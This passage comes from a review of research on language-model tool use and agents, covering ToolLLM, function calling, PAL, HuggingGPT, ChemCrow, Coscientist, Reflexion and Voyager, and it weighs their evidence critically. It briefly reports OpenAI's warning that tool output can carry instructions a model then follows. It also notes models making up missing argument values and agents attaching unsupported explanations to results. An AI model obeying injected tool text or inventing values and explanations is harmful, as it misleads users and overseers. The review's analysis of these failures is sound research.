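*ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, July 2023) extended training to sequences of tool calls. The researchers collected 16,464 working APIs, covering areas such as weather, sport and finance, from the online marketplace RapidAPI. ChatGPT wrote almost 200,000 instructions, some of which required several tools, and tried to carry them out with real calls. The researchers kept 126,486 successful solutions and fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B on them to produce ToolLLaMA.

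ChatGPT often failed when it worked through an instruction using ReAct's method, because one bad call could lead it into a loop. Qin and colleagues therefore added a function that the model can call at any step to give up on its current sequence of calls. The scaffold then returns to an earlier step, shows the model what it has already tried, and prompts it to try something different. The search follows one sequence of calls to its end before starting another, and stops at the first success.

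The pass rate is the share of instructions that a model completed within its budget. The averages, in per cent, were:

| Model | ReAct | Search with backing up |
|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA | 29.0 | 66.7 |
| ChatGPT | 40.2 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4 | 57.2 | 71.1 |
| Claude 2 | 6.8 | 22.6 |
| Vicuna and Alpaca | 0 | 0 |

Training clearly helped ToolLLaMA use tools. Vicuna and Alpaca, which other groups had fine-tuned from LLaMA for conversation, completed none of the instructions. But ToolLLaMA matched ChatGPT, whose outputs it was trained on, only when it used the search. Under ReAct, it was 11 points behind ChatGPT and 28 behind GPT-4.

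In a separate comparison using ChatGPT, a single ReAct run passed 35.3% of instructions, repeated runs at the same total cost as the search passed 44.5%, and the search passed 63.8%. About a third of the search's gain thus came from having more attempts, and the rest from the ability to back up and try something different.

ToolLLaMA did as well with tools from categories that were absent from its training data as with familiar ones. However, ChatGPT also wrote those test instructions, and a grader built on ChatGPT judged the answers. The grader agreed with people on 87.1% of pass judgements, but ToolLLaMA may still have had an advantage because it was trained to imitate ChatGPT's solutions.

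ToolLLaMA did much worse in an outside test. *TOOLVERIFIER* (Mekala, Weston and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 17 unfamiliar tools, for tasks such as weather reports and travel bookings, and counted a call as correct only if it returned exactly the right response. ToolLLaMA chose the right tool 38.9% of the time and got the whole call right 6.9% of the time. For home searches, it picked the right tool in 84% of cases but never filled in all the arguments correctly. NexusRaven-V2, another trained model with 13 billion parameters, got 50.7% of the calls right. Llama-2 70B, prompted with one worked example for each tool, got 58.8%, but it is ten times the size of ToolLLaMA, which was given only documentation and no examples.

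The original ToolLLM results are also hard to repeat, because the test, ToolBench, depends on services that outside companies can change or withdraw. *StableToolBench* (2024) reran four methods with the original settings and reports notably lower pass rates for all of them. Its researchers built a replacement test that uses stored responses where possible and simulated ones elsewhere. *SEAL* objects that the GPT-4 simulation adds randomness of its own. Researchers still use the replacement widely. *CodeTool* (2025) counts 765 solvable tasks in it, and *ParaTool* (2026) reports results on it.

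### Function calling becomes a product

OpenAI was already selling models trained to call tools when ToolLLM appeared. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), published on 13 June, introduced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to detect when a request needs a function and to write the call in JSON, a standard data format. Qin and colleagues used this feature to collect ChatGPT's solutions.

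A developer sends the model a description of each available function along with the user's message. For a question about the weather in Boston, the description might define a function, get_current_weather, that takes a location and a choice of Celsius or Fahrenheit. The model returns the function's name and arguments, and the developer's own program is the scaffold.

On the day OpenAI announced function calling, the developer and blogger Simon Willison wrote in *OpenAI: Function calling and other API updates* that it was in effect an implementation of the ReAct pattern. The loop is the same, though the announcement does not mention any written thought before a call. With function calling, developers no longer had to teach the format through worked examples and then search free text for something that looked like a call. They could also describe functions that the model had never encountered,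 whereas Toolformer knew only the five tools in its training data.

OpenAI said that the new models called functions more reliably, but the announcement is weak evidence of this because it gave no success rates and did not describe the training data. OpenAI also warned of a new risk, that text returned by a tool can contain instructions that the model then follows. It advised developers to use only trusted tools and to ask the user for confirmation before the model sends an email or buys something.

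### Training on the outcome

A model fine-tuned on recorded tool calls learns to imitate them, so if the recordings contain few mistakes, it gets little practice in recovering from errors. For this reason, researchers have increasingly turned to reinforcement learning since 2024, according to *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). The model attempts a whole task, making as many calls as it chooses, and training makes the choices that led to success more likely.

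TALM had done this in a simple form, with one call per question. The newer methods do what Toolformer could not. According to Hu and colleagues, Search-R1 trains reasoning and searching together and produces more effective searches than imitation alone. ReTool rewards a model for distinguishing problems that need a tool from those it can solve from memory. Companies also train their models this way, as OpenAI did with o3 and o4-mini.

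In reinforcement learning, it is hard to tell from a single success or failure at the end of a task with 30 calls which calls mattered. Hu and colleagues list this problem, known as credit assignment, among the main unsolved problems. They expect working products to combine reinforcement learning with prompting and fine-tuning on examples.

Some researchers have also moved closer to Toolformer's goal of learning without human examples. In *Tool-R0* (2026), one copy of a model invents tasks that require tools, another tries to solve them, and both improve through reinforcement learning. The researchers supply no demonstrations or tasks, but they report that the model learns to use tools and keeps improving, whereas some earlier attempts at this kind of self-play had stalled.

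Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025) followed Toolformer more directly in *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*. They gave Llama 3 a calculator, a Wikipedia search engine and a translator, and fine-tuned it on its own tool calls that had led to right answers. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, but results were mixed on the other three tests, which covered maths and better-known facts.

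Their tests before any fine-tuning suggest why. With access to tools, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 improved from 66.0% to 75.1% on maths problems but fell from 88.8% to 77.7% on TriviaQA. GPT-J had answered fewer than half the TriviaQA questions correctly without tools, so searching could hardly lower its score. A model that already answers most questions correctly can lose accuracy by looking things up, so choosing when to use a tool matters more for it.

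### What current tests find

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which grew out of the work on Gorilla, is now the usual test of this skill. *TinyLLM* (2025) describes it as including requests that need one call, several calls at once, no call, or a conversation over several turns. Many of its tasks still use Gorilla's method of comparing syntax trees. According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), the current version accepts arguments in a different order but requires the correct data type, such as a number where the function expects one.

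Choosing a function for a single request has become fairly easy. *ParaTool* leaves out the leaderboard's two simplest categories because the request already specifies which tool to use. Albayaydh and colleagues conclude from the published results that the best models handle single-turn calls well but do substantially worse when they must keep track of a conversation, plan a long series of calls, or decide whether to call a tool at all.

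Training a model to write calls in a fixed format has not removed these errors. Albayaydh and colleagues cite results for requests that offer several functions, where models in their dedicated function-calling mode made the wrong number of calls in an average of about 77.5 cases, compared with 21 for models that received the functions in an ordinary prompt. They also describe a study of unclear requests in which models tended to make up a plausible value for a missing required argument instead of asking the user.

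## Demonstrations with code, specialist models and laboratory tools

Toolformer's tools each returned a short piece of text, such as a date or the answer to a sum. Between May 2022 and the end of 2023, other groups connected language models to a programming language, collections of other AI models and laboratory robots. The evidence for these systems became weaker as their tasks became more open-ended, because a program can check a sum against an answer key, but there is no such key for the best way to illustrate a sentence or make a molecule.

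### Extracting numbers for a calculator

Karpas and colleagues, at the company AI21 Labs, designed MRKL (pronounced "miracle") around a router, a specialised neural network that sends each request to an expert module. A module can be another language model or an ordinary program such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database. Requests that fit no module go to a general language model. They leave how to choose among modules for a separate discussion and test the next step, when the router has already picked the calculator and must turn a sentence such as "How much is 58 plus 12?" into two numbers and an operation.

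The researchers trained a model with seven billion parameters by prompt tuning, which adjusts only ten artificial tokens placed before the input and leaves the model unchanged. The calculator did all the arithmetic, so any wrong answer came from giving it the wrong numbers or operation.

| Trained on | Tested on | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Adding single digits | Adding numbers of up to nine digits | 100% |
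| Numbers in words | Numbers in figures | 98.7% |
| Numbers in figures | Numbers in words | 15.6% |
| Addition | Division | 47.7% |
| One operation | A + B − C | 100% |
| One operation | The sum of A and the product of B and C | 1% |

Training on forty single-digit additions was enough to teach the model to pass numbers of any length tested to a calculator, whereas GPT-3, without a calculator, got only 9.3% of five-digit additions right. The weak result on numbers written as words, which Weng's overview also mentions, came from a model trained only on digits. After training on words, it got 98.8% of such problems right. Putting ten worked examples in the prompt worked much less well than this training. Accuracy on additions written in words was then 100% for two-digit numbers, but 38% for six-digit numbers and zero for nine-digit numbers.

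A model can evidently learn to use a calculator almost perfectly on a narrow range of problems. But all the problems came from templates, five for each operation, and the model failed on some combinations it had not been trained on. None of the templates required it to work out the calculation from a story, which is what makes word problems hard.

### Writing a program instead of an answer

In *PAL*, the model writes a whole Python program, and the interpreter runs it to get the answer. In one worked example in the prompt, the question is how much money Olivia has left from 23 dollars after buying five bagels at 3 dollars each.

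| Line of the program | Value when Python runs it |
|---|---|
| `money_initial = 23` | 23 |
| `bagels = 5` | 5 |
| `bagel_cost = 3` | 3 |
| `money_spent = bagels * bagel_cost` | 15 |
| `money_left = money_initial - money_spent` | 8 |

The model writes only the left-hand column. The worked examples don't include the values, so it never learns to guess them.

The main experiments used OpenAI's Codex. The scores below are percentages of correct answers on the GSM8K word problems and on GSM-Hard, the version with larger numbers.

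| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, answer only | 19.7 | 5.0 |
| PaLM, chain of thought | 56.9 | not tested |
| Codex, chain of thought | 65.6 | 23.1 |
| Codex, PAL | 72.0 | 61.2 |

PAL reports in its abstract a 15-point gain over PaLM on GSM8K, but Codex was already nearly nine points ahead of PaLM with an ordinary chain of thought. Having Codex write programs added another 6.4 points. When the researchers sampled 40 solutions to each problem and took the most common answer, PAL's lead over chain of thought shrank to 2.4 points, 80.4% against 78.0%. Writing programs helps much more on GSM-Hard, where the arithmetic is too difficult for the model to do without running code.

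The interpreter was essential, as the model solved only 23.2% of the GSM8K problems when it had to work out the program's result itself. Variable names also mattered, although their meaning has no effect on how Python runs the program. Replacing names such as `bagel_cost` with single letters cut the score from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% for chain of thought in the same comparison. Meaningful names seem to help the model keep track of what each number stands for.

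A Python interpreter cannot correct a mistake in the model's plan. In another of the paper's examples, a bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 and then 39, and gets 6 back from a shop. The chain of thought subtracts the returned loaves instead of adding them, which leaves 62 loaves instead of 74. The arithmetic is correct, so Python would have given the same wrong answer from the same plan.

PAL is the best-tested system in this group, because its comparison with chain of thought used the same model, the same problems and, where possible, the same worked examples. However, it is not an agent, because the program it generates runs only once, at the end, and the result is not returned to the model.

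### Code as the action format

If the model sees the result of its code and can write more code in response, the program becomes an action like any other. Voyager used code this way in Minecraft in 2023. According to *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), the 2024 system CodeAct showed that code works better than JSON calls on tasks that need several tools. JSON calls are still more common in working products.

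*Simulate to Generalize* (2026) suggests why code helps. An agent limited to one JSON call per step would need 30 steps to look up 30 customers, and would have to keep every reply in its context. A few lines of Python can look up all the customers and add up the results in a single step. Among the failed attempts the paper analyses, running out of steps accounted for 25.76% with JSON and 0.02% with Python.

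*Beyond Plain MCP* (November 2026), a controlled comparison, found that switching from ordinary tool calls to code raised the success rate by 13.4 points for a Qwen model and 19.3 points for a Nemotron model. The gain for a Gemma model was 2.5 points, which could be chance. With code, all three models used 70% to 90% fewer tokens. The advantage that PAL found in arithmetic therefore extends to general tool use, at least for some models.

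### HuggingGPT: choosing among other models

Python can calculate, but it cannot describe a photograph without a further model. Shen, Song and colleagues (2023), in *HuggingGPT*, used ChatGPT to hand out work to models on Hugging Face, a website where researchers and companies publish them. One request supplies a picture of a person and asks for a new picture in the same pose, based on a written description, and for a spoken account of the result. HuggingGPT handles it in four stages:

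1. **Planning.** ChatGPT writes a list of tasks in JSON. Here it listed six: detecting the pose, generating the picture, detecting objects, classifying the image, writing a caption and turning text into speech. Each entry names the tasks it depends on, and a placeholder stands for any file that does not exist yet, such as the detected pose.
2. **Model selection.** For each task, the scaffold finds models of the right type and shows ChatGPT the descriptions of the most downloaded ones. ChatGPT picks one and gives a reason.
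3. **Execution.** The scaffold runs the chosen models and replaces each placeholder with the real file. Tasks that do not depend on each other run at the same time.
4. **Reply.** ChatGPT receives the request, the plan, the chosen models and their outputs, and writes the answer.

ChatGPT writes the whole plan before any other model runs, so it cannot revise the plan if the pose detector fails. An agent using ReAct's method could, because it chooses each action after seeing the previous result.

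Even the paper's many successful examples contain slips. Shen and colleagues present one conversation as evidence that HuggingGPT can keep track of files that a user mentions. In it, the user asks for the outlines of a photograph, then for a new picture based on "the above canny image", meaning the outlines. The plan for the second request lists the original photograph as its input instead.

They also tried to measure the quality of the plans. Annotators submitted 3,497 requests, and GPT-4 wrote the reference plans. The scoring compared only the types of task, so a plan with the right task and the wrong file counted as correct. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, chose the right task for 52.6% of requests that needed only one task. For requests with branching plans, GPT-4 also judged each plan correct or incorrect, and it accepted 50.5% of GPT-3.5's plans.

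GPT-4 was not a reliable source of reference plans. Human experts wrote plans for 46 complex requests, and GPT-4 matched them on 41.4% of the requests with tasks in a simple sequence and 58.3% of those with branches. GPT-3.5 matched 18.2% and 20.8%. Some mismatches may have been reasonable alternatives, since there is often more than one way to fulfil a request, but with this much disagreement, GPT-4's plans can support only rough comparisons between models.

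Three human experts judged HuggingGPT's work on 130 requests. With GPT-3.5 as the controller, 91.2% of the plans could run and 63.1% of the final results satisfied the request. With the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, only 15.6% of the results did. The 63.1% is a favourable estimate of everyday performance, because the researchers wrote each request around three to five tasks from Hugging Face's list, while ordinary users would also ask for things that no available model can do.

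### ChemCrow's laboratory work

Bran, Cox and colleagues brought ReAct's loop to the laboratory within months. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (2023) describes their system, ChemCrow, which gives GPT-4 access to 18 tools. Some are general, such as web search, literature search, Python and a way to ask a person for help. Others look up a molecule's price or weight, compare two molecules, check for patents or safety problems, predict the product of a reaction, or plan how to make a desired product. One sends instructions to RoboRXN, a laboratory robot that IBM runs over the internet.

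A user asked ChemCrow to plan and carry out the synthesis of an insect repellent. ChemCrow searched for a suitable compound, chose DEET, and converted the name into SMILES, a notation for writing a molecule's structure as a line of text. IBM's planning software supplied the procedure. Such procedures often fail the checks of the robot that carries them out, for example because they specify too little solvent, so a language model inside the synthesis tool revised the procedure until it passed. The tool then asked the user for permission to start the synthesis.

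RoboRXN produced DEET and three known catalysts this way. Separately, a user had ChemCrow train a small statistical model on data about coloured compounds and propose a new compound that would absorb light most strongly at 369 nanometres. The compound's measured peak was at 336 nanometres.

These results show that a language model can take a chemical request through to a finished product, but they are weak evidence of how often it would succeed. Even if the four syntheses were the only ones attempted, a system that failed half the time would succeed four times in a row about 6% of the time. Four reported successes would be more likely if researchers could choose which attempts to report.

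It is also unclear how much GPT-4 contributed. In the journal version of the paper, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) add that a person using the same tools one at a time would probably have got the same result. IBM's software did most of the chemistry, while GPT-4 chose which tool to use next and gave it the right information. That skill is useful, but it is closer to what Toolformer and ToolLLM tested than to scientific research.

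### Expert chemists and GPT-4 as judges

ChemCrow and GPT-4 without tools also answered the same 14 questions and requests, which ChemCrow's creators had devised with expert chemists. Four chemists rated the answers for correct chemistry, quality of reasoning and task completion. Overall, they strongly preferred ChemCrow, especially on the more complex tasks.

The 2023 version of the ChemCrow paper reports that the chemists preferred ChemCrow on all three measures. The journal version reports similar ratings for ChemCrow and GPT-4 alone on quality of reasoning, which makes sense because GPT-4 did the reasoning in both cases. GPT-4 alone did better on easy tasks it could answer from memory, including how to make DEET, which ChemCrow had made with the robot. A later evaluation, *ChemToolAgent* (2024), similarly found that its improved set of tools helped on specialised tasks but not on general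 chemistry questions.

Bran and colleagues then had GPT-4 grade the same answers in the role of a teacher. It graded GPT-4 without tools above ChemCrow, whereas the chemists had graded ChemCrow higher. Its comments favoured fluent answers that looked complete, and it missed factual errors that the chemists found. Bran and colleagues conclude that a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question also lacks the knowledge to grade answers to it.

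This explanation is plausible, but the comparison was not quite fair. The automatic grader was instructed to consider only whether the answer addressed the task and whether the thought process was correct, whereas the chemists also rated the accuracy of the chemistry. This difference may explain part of the gap, but not all of it, because the chemists also found ChemCrow better at completing the tasks and the grader did not. The experiment gives reason to be cautious about model judges, but 14 tasks are too few to measure how unreliable they are.

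Later studies suggest that model judges do best when they have something to check an answer against. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports 88.3% agreement with people on legal questions that had official answers, and the judge was too strict in most of the disagreements. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 graded a university chatbot on a scale from 0 to 2. It could read the retrieved documents, and its average score for whether answers were based on them was 1.67, close to the human average of 1.63. Its average score for correctness was 1.44, compared with 1.24 from people, and its individual scores agreed with theirs only slightly more than would be expected by chance.

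Expert writing is harder to grade. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) found that a model's grades for legal exam papers differed substantially from those of human examiners. The background review in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites over 80% agreement between model judges and people on general chat, but adds that agreement varies with the task and the human raters' expertise, and that models tend to favour their own writing.

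Current models know much more chemistry than GPT-4 did. On the more than 2,700 questions in *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, the best models outscored the best chemists in the study on average. They would probably catch errors that GPT-4 missed in 2023. But they still failed some basic tasks and were overconfident, which is a serious flaw in a model used as a judge.

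### Coscientist's experiments

A group at Carnegie Mellon University built a similar system, Coscientist, independently of ChemCrow. The group first described it in April 2023 in *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models*, and published the full version that December in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023). In Coscientist, GPT-4 chooses among four commands, which search the web, run Python, search laboratory equipment manuals, and carry out an experiment.

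In the main demonstration, a user asked for two standard reactions that join carbon-based molecules using a palladium catalyst. Coscientist had a small robot that moves measured amounts of liquid between wells in a plastic plate, and a plate already loaded with the necessary chemicals. It looked up the reactions, chose the chemicals, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for the robot.

Coscientist's program used the wrong name for a function of the robot's heater. The heater was released after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have recalled the correct name. Coscientist searched the manual, corrected the name and ran the program again. Chemical analysis found the intended product of each reaction. This is a clear case of an agent using an observation to repair its own mistake.

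People had stocked the plate with suitable chemicals and moved the plates between machines, but Boiko and colleagues report that nobody made decisions for Coscientist in this experiment. The April paper says that Boiko "assisted and oversaw" the agent's experiments. In a simpler test, three wells held red, yellow and blue liquid, and Coscientist had to work out which was which by measuring the light they absorbed. It succeeded after a person prompted it to think about how different colours absorb light. In another test, it ran an analysis of a caffeine sample at a remote laboratory. The program ran correctly, but this did not guarantee a good measurement, because an air bubble had entered the instrument with the sample.

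The abstract also credits Coscientist with the "successful reaction optimization" of palladium reactions. This was a game played on published data. Two existing datasets listed the yield, the amount of product obtained, for every combination of certain conditions. Coscientist chose a combination, received the yield from the table and chose again, up to 20 times. The score for each choice was

normalised advantage = (yield − average yield) ÷ (highest yield − average yield)

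If the average yield were 40% and the highest 90%, a choice that gave 80% would score 0.8, and random choices would average zero. GPT-4's choices improved as it saw more results, and it did better than Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method for choosing the next experiment. Giving it ten sample yields at the start improved its first guesses but not its final result.

GPT-4 did well to find good combinations, since its twenty choices covered only 5.2% of those in one dataset and 6.9% in the other. But both datasets dated from 2018, and its training text may have included them. Boiko and colleagues argue that its first guesses would have been better if it had known the answers. That makes simple recall less likely, but papers that discuss which conditions work best may still have helped it. The game is better evidence than the robot demonstration of how consistently GPT-4 performed,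 but no one ran a new reaction to test its choices.

Other researchers could not fully repeat the work, because Boiko and colleagues withheld most of the code, data and prompts for safety reasons. They released a simpler version and let the journal's reviewers use the original.

### How often laboratory agents succeed

Later work has begun to report the missing success rates. *LabApprentice* (2026) cites a study in which language model agents wrote instructions for the workstations of an automated chemistry laboratory. Experts judged only 24.9% of 607 sets of instructions to be executable. The agents had trouble keeping track of containers, volumes and safety requirements, the kind of practical detail that people had largely handled in Coscientist's experiments.

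LabApprentice is an agent that writes code to operate laboratory instruments, saves the code and revises it in the lab. Instruments verify each step, so judging its success does not rely on the agent's own report or a model's assessment. Some test runs start without any saved code, so its contribution can be measured.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that an agent can follow a sound procedure, get a real result and then attach an unsupported explanation that nothing in the laboratory would catch. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly argues that checking whether the instruments worked and whether the science is valid require different methods. Its example is A-Lab, an automated laboratory for making inorganic materials, whose creators published a correction in January 2026 that revised their claims about which materials were new and which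 syntheses had worked.

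## Experiments with repeated attempts and memory: Reflexion, Voyager and Generative Agents

A ReAct agent starts every run with the same prompt, so if it fails a task and tries again, it has no record of the first attempt. In the spring of 2023, three research groups gave agents a memory of earlier events. Reflexion keeps notes on its failures, Voyager keeps program code that worked, and the characters in Generative Agents keep a kind of diary. All three leave the language model unchanged.

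### How Reflexion tries again

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, set up a cycle with these steps:

1. The actor, a language model using ReAct's loop or a plain chain of thought, attempts the task.
2. The evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded. Depending on the task, it is a simple rule, a comparison with the correct answer, a set of program tests or another call to a language model.
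3. After a failure, a language model reads the record of the attempt and writes a short note on what went wrong and what to do instead.
4. The scaffold resets the task and adds the note to the actor's prompt, and the actor starts again.

The scaffold keeps only the last one to three notes so they fit in the context window. Shinn and colleagues call the method verbal reinforcement learning. Unlike a reward alone, a note can identify the exact step that went wrong, but the model writing it may pick the wrong step.

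### One household task, two attempts

In one ALFWorld game, the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On its first attempt, it searches the drawers and then goes to desk 1, where the game lists both a mug and a lamp. It takes the mug, writes that it needs to find a lamp, and goes to desk 2. Desk 2 has no lamp, but the agent writes that it has found one and tries twice to use it. Nothing happens, and the attempt fails.

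In the note, the agent writes that it failed because it searched in the wrong order and should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It also records that the lamp is on desk 1. On the second attempt, it goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug, switches on the lamp and succeeds.

The diagnosis in the note is wrong. The first attempt failed because the agent tried to use the lamp while at the wrong desk. The order made no difference, and the agent again took the mug first on the second attempt. The useful part of the note was the lamp's location, which helped only because the game had reset to an identical room.

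### Results on household games and questions

Shinn and colleagues' best-known results come from ALFWorld, HotpotQA and HumanEval. HumanEval has 164 short programming problems. For each one, the model writes a function from a description, and hidden tests check the function.

| Test | Attempts with notes | Source of the success signal | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 games, GPT-3 | Up to 12 | The game, plus a rule for spotting stuck runs | About 75% | 97% |
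| HotpotQA, 100 questions, GPT-4 | Until three failures in a row | The official answer | 39% | 51% |
| HumanEval in Python, GPT-4 | Two | Tests written by the model | 80.1% | 91.0% |

In ALFWorld, the rule ended an attempt if the agent repeated a command and got the same reply more than three times, or if it used more than 30 commands. The comparison is fair because the agent without notes could retry in the same way, but it stopped improving after six or seven attempts. The gap of about 30 games is too large to be chance.

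The 97% is the share of games that the agent solved at least once in 12 attempts, so it is not comparable with ReAct's 71% on a single attempt. Every retry also used the same room, with the objects in the same places. Shinn and colleagues report that notes helped in two main ways, by making the agent's search of the room more thorough and by identifying early mistakes. The result is good evidence that notes help an agent solve a game it can replay, but it does not measure whether notes from one game help with the next.

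On HotpotQA, the scaffold told the agent whether each answer matched the official one. Agents without notes never solved a question on a retry after failing it the first time, even though they chose their words partly at random, so luck alone does not explain the gain from notes. A stricter baseline included the record of the last attempt in the prompt but no note. Adding the note raised the score by another eight points. This is the best measure of the note's contribution, but it amounts to only eight questions.

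Some of the gain may also come from rewording answers. HotpotQA's exact-match scoring rejects many correct answers, as Yao and colleagues had found with ReAct, and an agent told its answer is wrong can try a different phrasing.

Ozer, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MAR*, repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5, and its score rose from 32% to 44% over five attempts. This gain of 12 points matches the one in the appendix to *Reflexion*, which gives separate results for GPT-3.5, a rise from 26% to 38%. *MAR* instead compares its result with a rise from 34% to 51% in the original, which makes the replication look weaker.

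Ozer and colleagues also read the notes and found that many of them restated or defended the original mistake. On programming problems, the agent sometimes repeated an off-by-one error after reflecting on it. The researchers replaced the single critic with several that had different roles, plus a judge to combine their advice. This raised the HotpotQA score from 44% to 47%, or three more questions, but required many more calls to the model.

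Shinn and colleagues stopped testing Reflexion on WebShop after four attempts at 100 shopping requests because the agent was not improving and its notes were unhelpful. They concluded that the method does not work for tasks that require a lot of varied exploration.

### Programs and self-written tests

On HumanEval, the agent does not see the hidden tests while it works. The model writes up to six of its own tests, and the scaffold runs the program against them. If the program fails, the model writes a note and a new version. Ozer and colleagues describe the original procedure as one attempt and one retry. The 80.1% in the table is GPT-4's score with a single attempt, so this baseline, unlike the one in ALFWorld, did not include a retry.

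The method depends on good tests. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, Reflexion scored 77.1%, lower than the 80.1% of GPT-4 alone. The agent submitted a program once it passed all the tests the agent had written, but such programs were still wrong 16.3% of the time on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

Shinn and colleagues separated the effect of the tests from that of the notes on 50 of the hardest HumanEval problems, translated into the programming language Rust:

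| Self-written tests | Notes | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

The results got worse when the agent wrote notes but had no tests. It could not tell whether its program already worked, so it kept editing and broke some correct programs. Using both notes and tests raised the score by eight points, but that is a difference of only four problems. The gain also depends on the model. StarChat, a weaker open model, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without Reflexion.

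### Self-correction without outside feedback

The drop to 52% anticipated a broader finding in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether models could improve their answers to reasoning questions just by reviewing them. (Jie Huang, the first author, is not the Huang of the robot papers.) The model answered a question, criticised its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version the scaffold used the official answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right, while in the other the model had to decide whether to change its answer.

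| Model and test | First answer | Reviewed, with official answers | Reviewed twice, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

A little algebra shows why the signal matters so much. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and b the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

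score after review = a + (1 − a)f − ab

When the scaffold uses the official answers, the model never gets to change a right answer, so b is zero and the score cannot fall. Without them, the score rises only if f/b exceeds a/(1 − a). GPT-4 got 95.5% of its GSM8K questions right at first, so to raise its score it would have to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones.

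In multiple-choice tests such as CommonSenseQA, feedback that the first answer was wrong also eliminates one option, which improves the model's chance of guessing correctly on the next attempt.

In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for five dollars, spends 75 dollars in 30 days. When the next prompt told it to find problems with this answer, it replied that it had made a mistake. That prompt implies there is a problem to find, which may explain some of the lost accuracy. With the most favourable of three more neutral prompts, GPT-4-Turbo lost only half a percentage point on each of two tests, while Llama-2 lost about 20 points. The evidence is strong that this kind of review did not help, but the harm it did depended on the model and the prompt's wording.

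Huang and colleagues also tested a method in which three copies of GPT-3.5 debate the answer. With nine responses, the debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%. Any method that uses several responses needs to beat a majority vote among the same number of responses before its gains can be credited to the criticism. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) challenged their overall conclusion.

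Their objection applies to Reflexion's HotpotQA result, which depends on the official answers. It applies less to ALFWorld, where the game reports success, as some real tasks would. It does not apply to HumanEval, because running a program against tests provides new information even when the model wrote the tests. Huang and colleagues recommend this kind of outside feedback.

### Reflexion against plain retrying

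A different weakness of the HumanEval result is that the baseline was allowed only one attempt. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) reran Reflexion and two more elaborate agents, LDB and LATS, alongside some very simple methods. One method calls GPT-4 up to five times, stopping when the program passes the example tests that come with the problem. Another, which they call warming, does the same but makes the model's word choice a little more random each time. A third starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

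Kapoor and colleagues ran each method five times on all 164 problems and found no significant difference in accuracy between warming and the best agent. Reflexion cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. The third method was more accurate than a GPT-3.5 version of LDB, at less than half the cost. None of the papers on these agents had reported cost as a main result, and as far as Kapoor and colleagues knew, none had compared its agent with this kind of retrying.

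This largely removes HumanEval as evidence that written reflection improves programs. The closest thing to counterevidence is Shinn and colleagues' own Rust experiment, where retrying after failed tests helped only once they added notes. That experiment used harder problems, but only 50 of them. The two studies may also have used different tests to signal success. Kapoor and colleagues describe Reflexion as using the example tests supplied with the problems, but Shinn and colleagues had the model write its own. Kapoor and colleagues leave open whether reflection helps with harder programming, such as repairing faults in real software projects.

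### How Voyager builds up skills

Reflexion's notes apply to one task and disappear when the agent moves on. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, May 2023) describes an agent designed to build up abilities that last. The agent plays Minecraft, a game with no fixed goal in which players gather materials and make tools. Better materials require better tools, so a player normally progresses from wood to stone, iron and diamond.

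Voyager's work goes as follows:

1. GPT-4 proposes the next task, based on the agent's possessions and surroundings and on the tasks it has completed or failed. The prompt asks for something new that is not too hard.
2. The scaffold retrieves the five most relevant skills from a library, and GPT-4 writes a JavaScript program for the task. The program can call stored skills.
3. The game runs the program and returns progress messages and errors.
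4. A separate call to GPT-4 checks whether the task is complete and, if not, suggests what to change.
5. If the task is complete, the scaffold stores the program as a new skill. After four unsuccessful versions, the agent moves on to another task and may return to this one later.

In one case GPT-4 tried to make an acacia axe, got an error because the game has no such item, and rewrote the program to make a wooden axe from acacia planks. GPT-3.5 writes a description of each stored program, and the scaffold finds skills for a new task by comparing the task's vector with the vectors of these descriptions. In 309 test searches, the right skill was among the top five results 96.5% of the time.

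Voyager's self-check differs from the reviews that Huang and colleagues tested because GPT-4 can see what the agent is carrying. If the task was to kill a zombie, for example, rotten flesh in the agent's inventory shows that it succeeded. The check still fails sometimes, and once did not accept spider string as proof that the agent had beaten a spider.

### Voyager's lead over other agents

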